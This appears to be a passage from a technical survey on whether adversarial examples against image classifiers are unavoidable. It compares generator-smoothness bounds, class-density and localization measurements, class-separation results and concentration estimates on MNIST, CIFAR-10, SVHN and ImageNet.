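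The pixel count affects only L and the length of an image. Enlarging every image from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels, by repeating each pixel 49 times, multiplies both by 7 in L2. If the typical pixel value is 0.5, the length rises from 27.7 to 194 and the distance for half of the images rises from 0.73 to 5.1, which is 2.6% of the length in both cases. In L∞, the enlargement leaves L, the length and the distance unchanged.

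The generator's Lipschitz constant L cannot be arbitrarily small, because the generator must produce images that differ from one another. *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (Tam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total variance s² of a generator's output is at most the average sum of its squared derivatives. That sum is at most d_z·L², where d_z is the latent dimension, so L is at least s/√d_z. If each of an image's 3,072 values has a standard deviation of 0.25, s is 13.9.

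| Latent dimension | Smallest possible L (L2) | Distance for half of the images, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 3,072 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The last row describes independent normal pixel values, where d_z equals d and the generator only rescales its input. A larger latent space allows a smoother generator and hence a stronger bound, but does not guarantee either.

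Under L∞, L must be at least the standard deviation of the most variable input coordinate, whatever the latent dimension. If that standard deviation is 0.25, the theorem can guarantee a label change for at most 20% of images with ten equal classes and a perturbation of 8/255, and for at most 19% with 1,000 equal classes and a perturbation of 4/255. Under L0, the argument gives no useful bound, for the same reason that the cube proof gives none.

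### Perturbations that stay among generated images

In the theorem, the altered image must also be a generated image. Attackers have no such restriction, so their shortest successful perturbation may be shorter but never longer. Fawzi and colleagues prove that any classifier can be modified so that the shortest unrestricted perturbation is at least half as long as the shortest restricted one. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest generated image and then applies the original classifier.

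The second classifier gives each input the label that the first classifier assigns to the nearest generated image. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x to x′ and changes the second classifier's answer. The generated image nearest to x′ is no farther from x′ than x is, so it is at most twice as far from x as x′ is. The first classifier must label that image differently from x. The second classifier is therefore at least half as robust to arbitrary perturbations as the first is to perturbations that produce generated images.

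### Estimates for SVHN and CIFAR-10

To compute numerical bounds, Fawzi and colleagues trained one DCGAN generator, an early convolutional design, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and another on CIFAR-10. They drew 100 latent vectors and used gradient ascent to find, within a given latent distance of each, the image that differed most from the one the vector generated. They let a small share of latent vectors exceed the resulting smoothness limit and subtracted that share from the guarantee.

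The table gives the L2 distance within which a quarter of the images change label, as a fraction of the typical length of a latent vector or an image. The last column gives the highest value among the three networks tested on each dataset.

| Dataset | Distance measured | Limit for any classifier | Highest value measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | between latent vectors | 0.016 | 0.0066 |
| SVHN | between generated images | 0.36 | 0.033 |
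| SVHN | to any image | 0.36 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | between latent vectors | 0.016 | 0.0036 |
| CIFAR-10 | between generated images | 0.10 | 0.0083 |
| CIFAR-10 | to any image | 0.10 | 0.0020 |

The latent limit follows from the theorem alone. For ten classes, r is 0.16, while the latent vector has length 10. The networks come within a factor of 2.4 to 4.4 of this limit. The gap is much larger in image space, about 50-fold for arbitrary perturbations on CIFAR-10, even for an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images). Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their smoothness estimate makes the image-space limit too loose.

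The published limit of 0.10 is relative to image length, so comparing it with a budget requires a length. At a length of 27.7, the limit is an L2 distance of 2.8. DCGAN generators usually output values between −1 and 1, and if the length refers to that scale, the distance is about 1.4 on the [0,1] scale. These distances are roughly three to six times the budget of 0.5. If the generator stretches short and long steps by the same factor, the theorem guarantees that perturbations of size 0.5 can change the label of about 5% to 10% of images. The adversarially trained network already misclassifies 16% of unaltered images, so the bound does not constrain it.

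### One generator for each class

A single generator must cross from one class to another somewhere, and it may be very steep there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, used conditional generators, which in effect have a separate map for each class. A latent step then never leaves the class, so they expanded the classifier's errors instead. If a share e_i of class i is misclassified, then

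share of class i within ε of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(e_i) + ε/L_i) − δ,

where L_i is the smoothness constant of that class's generator and δ is the share of latent vectors around which the constant fails. With ε/L_i = 1 and 5% errors in every class, no classifier can be more than about 74% robust.

Zhang and colleagues estimated L_i in L2 for two generators. For a generator of MNIST digits, the estimates include 7.9 for the digit 0 and 10.3 for the digit 4. For BigGAN, they used ten ImageNet classes and shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, and the estimates include 10.4 for hartebeest and 14.5 for jeeps. They then trained robust classifiers on generated images and attacked those classifiers. The limits assume an error rate of at least 1.5% in every MNIST class and 15% in every ImageNet class.

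| Generated images | | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | limit for any such classifier | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| MNIST | best trained classifier | 94.8% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | limit for any such classifier | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | best trained classifier | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

With no attack, the limits would be 98.5% on MNIST and 85% on the ImageNet classes. At ε = 3, the theorem lowers them by only 1.3 and 5 points. A smoothness constant of 15 reproduces the ImageNet limits, and with that constant the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 lowers the limit by less than one point. The ImageNet images here are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, so an L2 budget of 3 is far more severe for them than for full-size ImageNet images.

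The true limits are probably higher still, because the procedure underestimates L_i by taking the steepest change among 2,000 random points around each latent vector. If an image changed along only one latent direction, the steepest of 2,000 random directions in 100 dimensions would show about a third of the true slope.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an unconditional generator on MNIST and estimated its constant at 27. They report that the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues is vacuous for this generator below ε = 3. This is true of the simplified bound, which applies only at latent distances above 0.67, and so to perturbations above 18. But the full sum over ten equal classes still guarantees that about 18% of images can be made to change label at ε = 3. The conditional bound guarantees a much smaller share because it expands a 1.5% error set, while the full sum expands the 90% of images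 outside each class. However, an unconditional generator also produces images halfway between two digits, which no classifier can label reliably.

To find out whether the gap comes from the theorem or from training, Zhang and colleagues attacked the same classifiers with generated images only. Robustness was much higher and closer to the limit, especially on the ImageNet classes. In principle, a classifier could keep its answers on generated images and be right everywhere else, so this higher figure estimates what some classifier could achieve. It may be too high, since the search for attacks in the latent space can miss some. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inevitability results do not apply to real image distributions. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that this bound does not explain the observed failures.

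### Real images and newer generators

All these limits apply to generated images, whose distribution may differ from that of real images, as Prescott and colleagues point out. Fawzi and colleagues prove a version for real images that adds a correction δ, the average distance generated images would have to move to match the real distribution. For ten equal classes, the average distance to a different label is then at most 0.47·L + δ. They do not estimate δ for their generators. Keeping δ below 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would require generated images to match real ones to within about 2.3 steps out of 255 per value.

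A better generator can also make the bound weaker, because fitting well-separated classes can require a larger Lipschitz constant L. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that mapping normal data to two equal normal clusters, with standard deviation σ and centres D apart, requires L to be at least σ·exp(D²/(8σ²)). At D = 8σ, this is about 3,000σ. If there are no images between the classes, no finite L is enough.

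The bound should be somewhat weak here, because a boundary halfway between distant clusters is robust to small perturbations, but using a single constant L exaggerates the weakness. At D = 8σ, an attacker can reach the halfway boundary from 99% of points with a perturbation of 6.3σ, while the theorem guarantees this only at about 7,700σ. The steep part of the map lies in the nearly empty region between the clusters, yet it sets L everywhere. Allowing for rare steep places, as Fawzi and colleagues did, reduces the problem only if those places are rare enough.

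Literature searches up to October 2026 found no such estimates for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. The theorem could cover them, because Salmona and colleagues describe a diffusion sampler as a map from d·(N + 1) normal values, where N is the number of steps. For CIFAR-10 with 1,000 steps, that is about 3.1 million values. However, L is hard to estimate for the whole chain. Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models can produce separate clusters while the network applied at each step stays fairly smooth, but the complete map can still be steep. Tam and colleagues prove that well-separated clusters force large derivatives in any such map, including discretised diffusion samplers.

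Diffusion models have instead produced guarantees for particular classifiers. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) reports over 70% certified robustness on CIFAR-10 for L2 perturbations below 0.5. Fawzi and colleagues noted that, by their theorem, natural images cannot come from a very smooth map with a high-dimensional latent space if human vision resists small perturbations. If, as for the certified classifier, at most 30% of images can change label under perturbations below 0.5, then any single map that reproduces CIFAR-10 must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least about 2.6. That is nearly twice the minimum that the variance of the images requires when d_z = 100.

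## How densely image classes fill pixel space

The bounds in pixel space depend on the density ceiling U_c, not on a generator's smoothness constant. Shafahi and colleagues treat a low U_c as a sign of visual complexity, because complex classes spread over more of the cube, but they do not estimate it for any dataset. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have since measured a related quantity, and their figures imply that U_c is far outside the range where the theorem guarantees anything.

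### The break-even density

The guaranteed share of failures, 1 − U_c·δ(ε), reaches zero when U_c equals 1/δ(ε), the break-even density at budget ε. The table gives this density for the two L2 budgets when the class region fills half of the cube.

| Budget | δ(ε) | Break-even density | The same, per value | Compression that rules out a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 1.0007 | 3 of 24,576 bits |
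| ImageNet, L2 3 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ | 1.0002 | 45 of 1.2 million bits |

Even slight restrictions on pixel values can bring a class to the ImageNet limit, because density multiplies across the values. If each of the 150,528 values uses only about 99.98% of its range, U_c reaches 4 × 10¹³. A class that never uses one of the 256 brightness levels, and is otherwise uniform, has a U_c of about 170,000 at CIFAR-10's size and about 10²⁵⁶ at ImageNet's, which makes the bound vacuous for both.

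The last column uses the link between density and compression. At 8 bits per value, a uniform distribution gives every possible image the same probability. If a lossless compression program saves B bits per image on average, at least one image in the class must have at least 2^B times that probability, so U_c is at least 2^B. The bound is therefore vacuous at 0.5 if any program saves more than 3 bits per CIFAR-10 image on average. Ordinary formats such as PNG usually save far more than that on photographs.

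Smaller class regions raise the density limit, but not by enough. The break-even density is about 180 (7 bits) on CIFAR-10 for a region that fills a tenth of the cube, and about 7 × 10²⁵ (86 bits) on ImageNet for a region that fills a thousandth of it. For half-cubes, the L∞ and L0 budgets allow densities of only about 2 to 10.

### Boxes around three image datasets

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues built three hierarchical datasets by shrinking high-resolution images to several sizes, so the content stays the same while the input dimension d changes. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes. Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images in ten classes, one for each image generator.

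To estimate how much of the cube a class occupies, they drew a box around it. They first rotated the axes to the class's principal components: the direction in which its images vary most, then the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. Along each new axis they took the distance between the two most extreme images as the side of the box. If the box has volume V, the localization rate is

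λ = −ln(V)/d.

A rate of 0 means the box has the same volume as the cube. A rate of 0.80 means its sides have a geometric mean of 0.45. The whole class lies in the box, so its average density there is 1/V, and U_c is at least exp(λd).

This procedure needs more images than dimensions, because a smaller set has zero width in some directions and its box has zero volume. At 96 by 96 pixels d is 27,648, but a VegSeed class has only 300 photographs. The group generated at least 30,000 images per class with flips, rotations, crops, filters and JPEG compression, making 100 versions of each VegSeed photograph, 60 of each Food-30 photograph and 36 of each ResynthDB image. They made these measurements only up to 96 by 96 pixels. For a box around a whole dataset, they averaged the nearly identical results from ten random subsets of 35,000 images.

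| Dataset | Box around | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | a class, on average | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed | the whole dataset | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | a class, on average | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30 | the whole dataset | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | a class, on average | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
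| ResynthDB | the whole dataset | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For individual classes, λ ranges from 0.66 for pizza at 32 pixels to 2.97 for sponge gourd seeds at 96 pixels. The volume would shrink exponentially with d even if λ were constant, and it shrinks faster than that because λ rises with d in every row. λ probably rises because neighbouring pixels become more alike as an image gains pixels, so the differences between them add many directions in which the class hardly varies.

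For the average VegSeed class, these rates imply that U_c is at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷ at 32×32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, where the break-even density is 9.5. At 96×96 pixels, U_c is at least about 10³⁴⁹⁰⁰.

### The perturbation at which the bound starts to bind

For U_c = exp(λd), the L2 condition πε² ≈ λd gives the break-even perturbation

ε = √(λd/π).

For λ = 0.80 and d = 3,072 this is about 28, or about 56 times the CIFAR-10 budget. The true figure can only be higher, since exp(λd) is a lower limit on U_c. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write the resulting formula as a lower limit on the probability of failure, but it is the most that the theorem could guarantee, which makes their conclusion stronger.

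| VegSeed image size | Break-even ε | Distance that can turn any image mid-grey | Diameter of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 28.0 | 27.7 | 55.4 |
| 48 pixels | 54.3 | 41.6 | 83.1 |
| 64 pixels | 84.4 | 55.4 | 110.9 |
| 96 pixels | 160 | 83.1 | 166.3 |

No image is more than √d/2 from the uniform mid-grey image at the centre of the cube. An attacker with that budget can turn every input into that grey image, so every classifier fails on all classes but one, and no theorem is needed to show it. The break-even ε passes √d/2 when λ exceeds π/4 ≈ 0.785, as it does for the average class in all three datasets at every size. When λ exceeds π, the break-even ε exceeds the cube's diameter, so the bound would not guarantee adversarial examples even if the attacker could replace any image with any other. No class in the published table reaches π. If the VegSeed average kept rising at its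 latest pace, it would pass π at a little over 100 pixels a side.

Successful perturbations in the group's own attacks typically had a mean squared error between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The theorem gives a guarantee at 10⁻⁴ only if λ is below about 0.0003, which is about 1/2,500 of the average λ for VegSeed at 32 pixels.

### Biases in the measured rate

A box has corners that the data do not reach, so it overstates the volume that a class occupies. For example, uniform noise fills the cube exactly, so its true rate λ is 0, but the box gives λ ≈ −0.86. Along a principal component, noise images are nearly normally distributed with standard deviation 0.29, and 30,000 of them span about 8.2 standard deviations, so the sides of the box are about 2.4 long. The method can therefore understate localization considerably.

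The limited number of images has the opposite effect, because the narrowest principal directions look narrower than they are when d is close to the number of images. For 30,000 independent, normally distributed images, a standard formula from random matrix theory gives an error in λ of about +0.03 at 32 pixels and +0.39 at 96 pixels. This accounts for only a small part of the rise in λ from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed.

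Augmentation matters more, because its copies are not independent images. After centring, 300 photographs span at most 299 directions, which is about 10% of the dimensions at 32 pixels and 1% at 96 pixels. In all other directions, the width of the box comes entirely from the augmentation. A class would look too narrow if the alterations were mild and too wide if they were unrealistic. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the augmentation as a numerical device and do not claim that it samples the true class faithfully. The exact values of λ, and how fast they rise, are therefore not very reliable.

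The compression argument gives a lower bound on U_c without using boxes or augmentation. If a lossless program compresses the images of a class from 8 bits per value to 6 on average, U_c is at least 4^d, a rate of 1.39. Saving only 1% of the bits would still imply a rate of 0.055, about 180 times the 0.0003 that the theorem requires.

A better reference region could lower the rates, as it did for images spread evenly over a box of side 0.9. Measured against the box around its whole dataset, the average class at 32 pixels has a rate of 0.37 on VegSeed, 0.17 on Food-30 and 0.11 on ResynthDB. But even a rate of 0.11 means a density of about 10¹⁴⁷ relative to the dataset's box. The sides of that box also differ greatly in length, and the L2 inequality for a box weakens in proportion to its longest side. If the longest side were 1, the break-even ε for ResynthDB would be 10.4, about 21 times the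 CIFAR-10 budget. The actual longest side is probably much greater than 1, because images differ a lot in overall brightness.

### What robustness requires of the data

A vacuous bound leaves open whether a robust classifier exists. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved a necessary condition and a sufficient condition on the data for such a classifier to exist.

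Robust classification requires localization, meaning that at least one class has most of its probability in a small volume. If the data lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the attacker has an L2 budget of ε, and some classifier fails under attack on at most a share δ of inputs, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·exp(−dε). Here C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. If there are K equally common classes, the same holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ.

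The proof reverses the class-region argument. Let A be the region with label c, and let S be the points of A that no allowed perturbation can move out of it. The ε-expansion of S fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, expanding a set by ε increases the d-th root of its volume by at least ε times the d-th root of the unit ball's volume. The volume of S is therefore at most (1 − ε)^d times the volume of A, which is below C·exp(−dε). Since the classifier is robust, almost all of the class lies in S.

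An example from Pal and colleagues shows why the size of C matters. In a dataset of 95% dogs and 5% cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is 95% accurate, and no perturbation can change its answer. But its region for dogs is the whole space, so the theorem implies very little about how localized the dog images are.

The condition is weak at benchmark budgets. Placing the cube for CIFAR-10 images inside a ball of radius 1 shrinks all lengths by a factor of 27.7, so a budget of 0.5 becomes 0.018. The theorem requires a set with at most about 10⁻²⁴ of the ball's volume, but the whole cube takes up only about 10⁻⁹⁶⁶ of the ball, so even uniform noise meets the requirement. The cube inequality is stricter. If a class region fills at most half of the cube, the inputs that are safe at 0.5 must fit in 10.5% of the cube. The measured classes fit in far less, so this condition does not rule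 out a robust classifier for them.

Localization alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes can concentrate in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add separation. Suppose that each class k has a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and that at most a fraction γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier fails on at most δ + γ of inputs at budget ε. It gives label k to every point within ε of S_k, except where two such regions overlap. If x is in S_k and more than 2ε from the other sets, no step of length at most ε can bring it within ε of another class's set, so its label cannot change. The proof uses the separation between the sets but not their volume.

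The sphere theorem gives no guarantee for one of their examples. Class 1 surrounds a fixed point on the unit sphere, with angles from that point distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The theorem guarantees nothing for class 1 because its density has no upper limit, and it does not apply to class 2 because that class fills more than half of the sphere. A flat boundary between the classes is robust, since a step of 0.01 takes only 10% of class 1 across it and almost none of class 2. In high dimension, nearly all of the sphere's area is far from the boundary.

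These results show that a robust classifier exists, but in general they give no method for training one, and Pal and colleagues note that finding one may be computationally hard. They build one for data near several low-dimensional flat subspaces and test it on MNIST images scaled to length 1. On these images, the accuracy certified by randomized smoothing falls below chance at an L2 perturbation size of about 0.06. Their classifier is still certified against some larger perturbations, because its certified region is a polyhedron that extends further in some directions than in others. Each method certifies some perturbations that the other does not.

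### The same theorems for changed pixels

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) proves the L0 counterparts. If a classifier withstands k changed values on a share 1 − δ of the data, at least one class has that share of its probability in a set of volume at most C·exp(−k²/d). C is 1 divided by the volume outside the class region, so it is at most 2 when the region fills no more than half of the cube. The result uses Talagrand's inequality in reverse and is loose in the same way as the forward version.

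At the budgets in use, people's ability to recognise ImageNet images after a few pixels change does not imply that the dataset is localized, although Pal and colleagues argue that it does. With whole pixels as coordinates, robustness to 100 changed pixels limits a class to 1.6 times the volume of the cube, which rules out nothing. The limit falls below the full cube only for a viewer who withstands more than 187 arbitrary pixel changes. A viewer who withstands 1,000 changes, 2% of the pixels, would show that a class fits in about four billionths of the cube, which is still a far weaker constraint than the measured rates.

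Their sufficient condition applies to any measure of distance, including L0. For example, they place two classes in small cubes at opposite corners of the image space, where each class's density is at most about e^d. The sparse bound is then vacuous for any number of changed pixels. A classifier that labels an image as dark or light by counting the values below ½ would withstand changes to just under half of the values.

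They also build a classifier, Box-NN, from this idea. It learns a collection of boxes, each with a label and an allowed range for every pixel, and gives an image the label of the nearest box. The L0 distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most 1, so if the nearest box with a different label is m pixels farther away than the nearest box overall, an attacker must alter at least m/2 pixels to change the label.

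On MNIST, Box-NN certifies at least half of the test images against changes to 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method tested. On Fashion-MNIST, it certifies at least half against changes to 22 pixels, compared with 16. Earlier methods certify more images when very few pixels change. Pal and colleagues report that the boxes are much harder to learn on more complicated datasets, so these results do not show that classes of photographs are as well separated as classes of digits or clothing.

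### Measured distances between classes

Separation between classes makes a robust classifier possible, so the distances between real classes matter. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in L∞ in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances and the customary budgets for each dataset. Yang and colleagues used smaller budgets than is customary for MNIST (0.1) and ImageNet (0.005).

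| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual budget | Half of the smaller distance, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 8/255 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 8/255 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 4/255 | 5.7 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of the same picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, contains three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

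If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class is correct on every image, even after any perturbation up to r. Yang and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness on these datasets. If the measured gaps also hold for the image distributions, no valid class-region bound could show that failures are unavoidable at these L∞ budgets.

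That condition is the weak point, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because their theorem concerns every image that a class can produce and they measured finite samples. They reply that any close pairs must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. Their measurements support the existence of a robust classifier but do not identify one, because the full extent of each class is unknown. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the nearest known image of its own class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would then mislabel it.

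The measurements also provide little information about the other norms. A gap of 0.212 in L∞ guarantees only an L2 distance of at least 0.212 between two images, but protecting both against the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 requires a distance above 1. Xiong and colleagues found no standard way of measuring separation on real datasets.

The distance between classes also does not determine how robust a trained classifier is. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared versions of MNIST whose brightness scales give them equal distances between classes. In one group, classifiers reached 91.3% accuracy under attack on smoothed digits, but 94.6% and 98.6% on the two rescaled versions.

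### Thickening a thin class

To handle images that lie on a thin surface, Shafahi and colleagues add uniform noise of up to η to each value and then attack the noisy image. If the attack succeeds on a share s of the noisy images, at least a share s of the originals can be misclassified after a perturbation no larger than the noise and the attack combined. Whether this restores the bound depends on how much noise is needed to bring U_c down.

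Suppose that k of the d values vary freely and evenly between 0 and 1, and the class fixes the other d − k values at ½. With noise, each fixed value spreads over an interval of width 2η, so

U_c = (1/(2η))^(d−k).

The table uses d = 3,072 and k = 100, the latent dimension of the generators that Fawzi and colleagues trained.

| Noise per value, up to | Typical L2 length of the noise | Further L2 perturbation before the bound binds |
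|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.5 | 57 |
| 8/255 | 1.0 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 26 |
| 0.45 | 14.4 | 10 |

If the noise fits within the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the break-even perturbation is longer than the diameter of the cube. Stronger noise shortens the perturbation, but by then the noise alone is many times larger than the budget. U_c falls to 1 only with noise of up to 0.5 per value, which makes the fixed values completely random.

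The reply works only for a surface that is thin in very few directions. With noise of up to 0.1, the bound guarantees some failures at the CIFAR-10 budget if at most one of the 3,072 values is fixed across the class. At the ImageNet budget of 3, at most 19 of the 150,528 values can be fixed.

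## Concentration measured from image samples

The class-region argument gives no guarantee for photographs because their classes fill so little of pixel space. The error-set argument depends on how fast a set of errors grows under the real distribution of images, which the concentration function h measures, and it needs no upper bound on density. That distribution has no known formula, but several groups have estimated h from image datasets, which are samples from it.

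### Searching for a slow-growing set

The definition of h takes the smallest expansion over all possible sets, which no computer can search. Mahloujifar and colleagues instead search a family of simple sets, such as unions of balls. They fix a budget ε and an error floor α, the lowest error rate the classifier may have. Among the sets in the family that contain at least a share α of the training images, they look for the one whose ε-expansion contains the fewest training images. They then measure the shares of held-out images in that set and in its expansion.

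A family of sets that is too flexible can produce misleading results. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the set could consist of 1% of the sampled images. For small ε, its expansion would contain hardly any other sampled images, but a new image would almost never land in it, so its true probability is close to zero. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that shares measured on a sample are reliable for every set in a family at once if neither the family nor its ε-expansions are too complex. Unions of balls qualify because their expansions are also unions of balls. Mahloujifar and colleagues also tried sets defined by neural networks, which have no such proof, and found large differences between training and held-out images.

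For half-spaces, the proof by Prescott and colleagues requires a sample of order d·ln d/δ² for an accuracy of δ. At CIFAR-10's dimension and an accuracy of one percentage point, that is about 250 million images, ignoring a constant factor, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000. The held-out images are better evidence, because once the search has chosen a set, 30,000 new images are enough to measure a share near 6% to within about 0.3 points.

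Because h is a minimum, the expansion of any particular set gives only an upper limit on h. If a set with probability 5% expands to only 6%, concentration cannot rule out a classifier with 5% errors and 94% robustness. If the best set found expands to 60%, that doesn't establish a limit on robustness, because a slower-growing set may lie outside the family or the search may have missed one inside it.

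Prescott and colleagues showed that a search can greatly overestimate concentration. For 784 independent standard normal values and an L∞ budget of 1, a set with probability 5% must grow to at least 26%. The method of Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that grew from 6.2% to 89.8%. Using this result as an estimate of h would imply that robustness above about 10% is impossible, when the true limit is 74%.

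### A half-space for MNIST

Gilmer and colleagues made the first such measurement, as a check on their own sphere theorem. They used the first principal component of the MNIST training images, the direction in which the images vary most, and placed a flat boundary across it so that 1% of the training images lay beyond. This half-space also contained 1% of the test images, and the average L2 distance from a test image to it was 6.59.

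For uniform data in the cube, the average distance to any set with probability 1% is at most about 0.93. MNIST allows a much larger distance because its images are very unevenly spread. About 100 principal directions account for most of the variation, and a boundary across the one with the most variance is far from most images. But a half-space across a low-variance direction had probability 0.0001 and an average distance of only 0.084.

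| Error set on MNIST | Probability | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space along the main direction | 1% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The distances for the two networks come from attacks, which may miss the nearest error, so the true distances are probably smaller. The comparison shows that a 1% error rate on MNIST does not force a classifier's average distance below 6.59. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that robustness on MNIST can improve without a lower error rate, which is not possible on their spheres.

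Benchmarks count how many images lie within a given budget, which an average distance does not show. Later work therefore measured the share of images inside the ε-expansion.

### Boxes for L∞ and balls for L2

For L∞, Mahloujifar and colleagues use the region outside a collection of boxes as the error set, to keep errors away from crowded parts of the image space, where a small expansion would take in many images. They rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour and group the most crowded ones into clusters. They draw the smallest box around each cluster and enlarge it by ε on every side. The error set is everything outside the enlarged boxes, so expanding it by ε reaches only as far as the original boxes, and the images inside those are safe. They adjust how many images go into the clusters until the error set meets the floor α.

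The L2 search builds the error set from balls centred on training images. It adds one ball at a time, each time choosing the ball whose expansion takes in the fewest additional images.

Using more boxes fits the training images better, but past a certain number the fit to new images gets worse. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40 boxes, the expansion contained 13.7% of training images and 18.1% of test images. The group chose the number of boxes by the result on the test images, which makes the reported figures slightly optimistic.

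### Half-spaces for L∞

Boxes do badly on normal data because an L∞ attacker can move every value at once. To contain 95% of points with 784 standard normal values, a single box must extend about 4 standard deviations from the centre in every direction. If the box shrinks by 1 standard deviation on each side, about 88% of points have at least one value outside it, which is close to the 89.8% that the search found.

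Prescott and colleagues used half-spaces instead, because half-spaces expand most slowly in the cases that their theorem for normal data solves exactly. The distance to a half-space also has a simple formula, so there is no need to search for the nearest point. Under L∞, a half-space with weights w expands slowly if the data vary a lot along w and the absolute weights have a small sum. These conditions usually conflict, because the direction of greatest variance tends to have many nonzero weights, while the sum is smallest when only one weight is nonzero.

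The search takes each principal component, raises its entries to a power while keeping their signs, and rescales the result. Higher powers make the largest entries dominate, which turns the direction towards a single coordinate. For each direction, the search places the boundary so that a share α of the images lies beyond it. It then keeps whichever of these half-spaces expands least. On the normal data, it found a set that grew from 5.2% to 26.4%, almost exactly the true minimum, and about 1,000 samples were enough to come within one percentage point.

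The table gives the share of held-out images in each set before and after expansion under L∞.

| Dataset | Error floor | ε | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.2 | 1.11% → 5.89% | 1.24% → 1.52% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% | 1.27% → 1.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.1 | 5.92% → 11.56% | 5.33% → 6.04% |
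| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.2 | 6.00% → 14.82% | 5.34% → 6.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 6.13% → 18.87% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |

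On SVHN, boxes gave 12.46% at a budget of 0.02 and 13.82% at 0.03. They also overfit there, as the error set contained 5.2% of the training images but 8.8% of the test images.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using half-spaces instead of the earlier family of sets on the same images raises the robustness that concentration is known to allow from about 82% to above 93%. On MNIST, Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their boxes with an adversarially trained network that failed on 10.7% of images at 0.3. Their best set for the network's error rate on unperturbed images expanded to 8.3%, and they suggested that the network was close to the limit. The half-space expands to only 1.75%, so the network was not close to any limit set by concentration.

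The next table gives the L2 results. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose L2 budgets whose balls have roughly the same volume as the L∞ balls. They also ran the half-space method of Gilmer and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Error floor | ε | Balls | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.58 | 1.07% → 2.19% | 1.18% → 3.92% |
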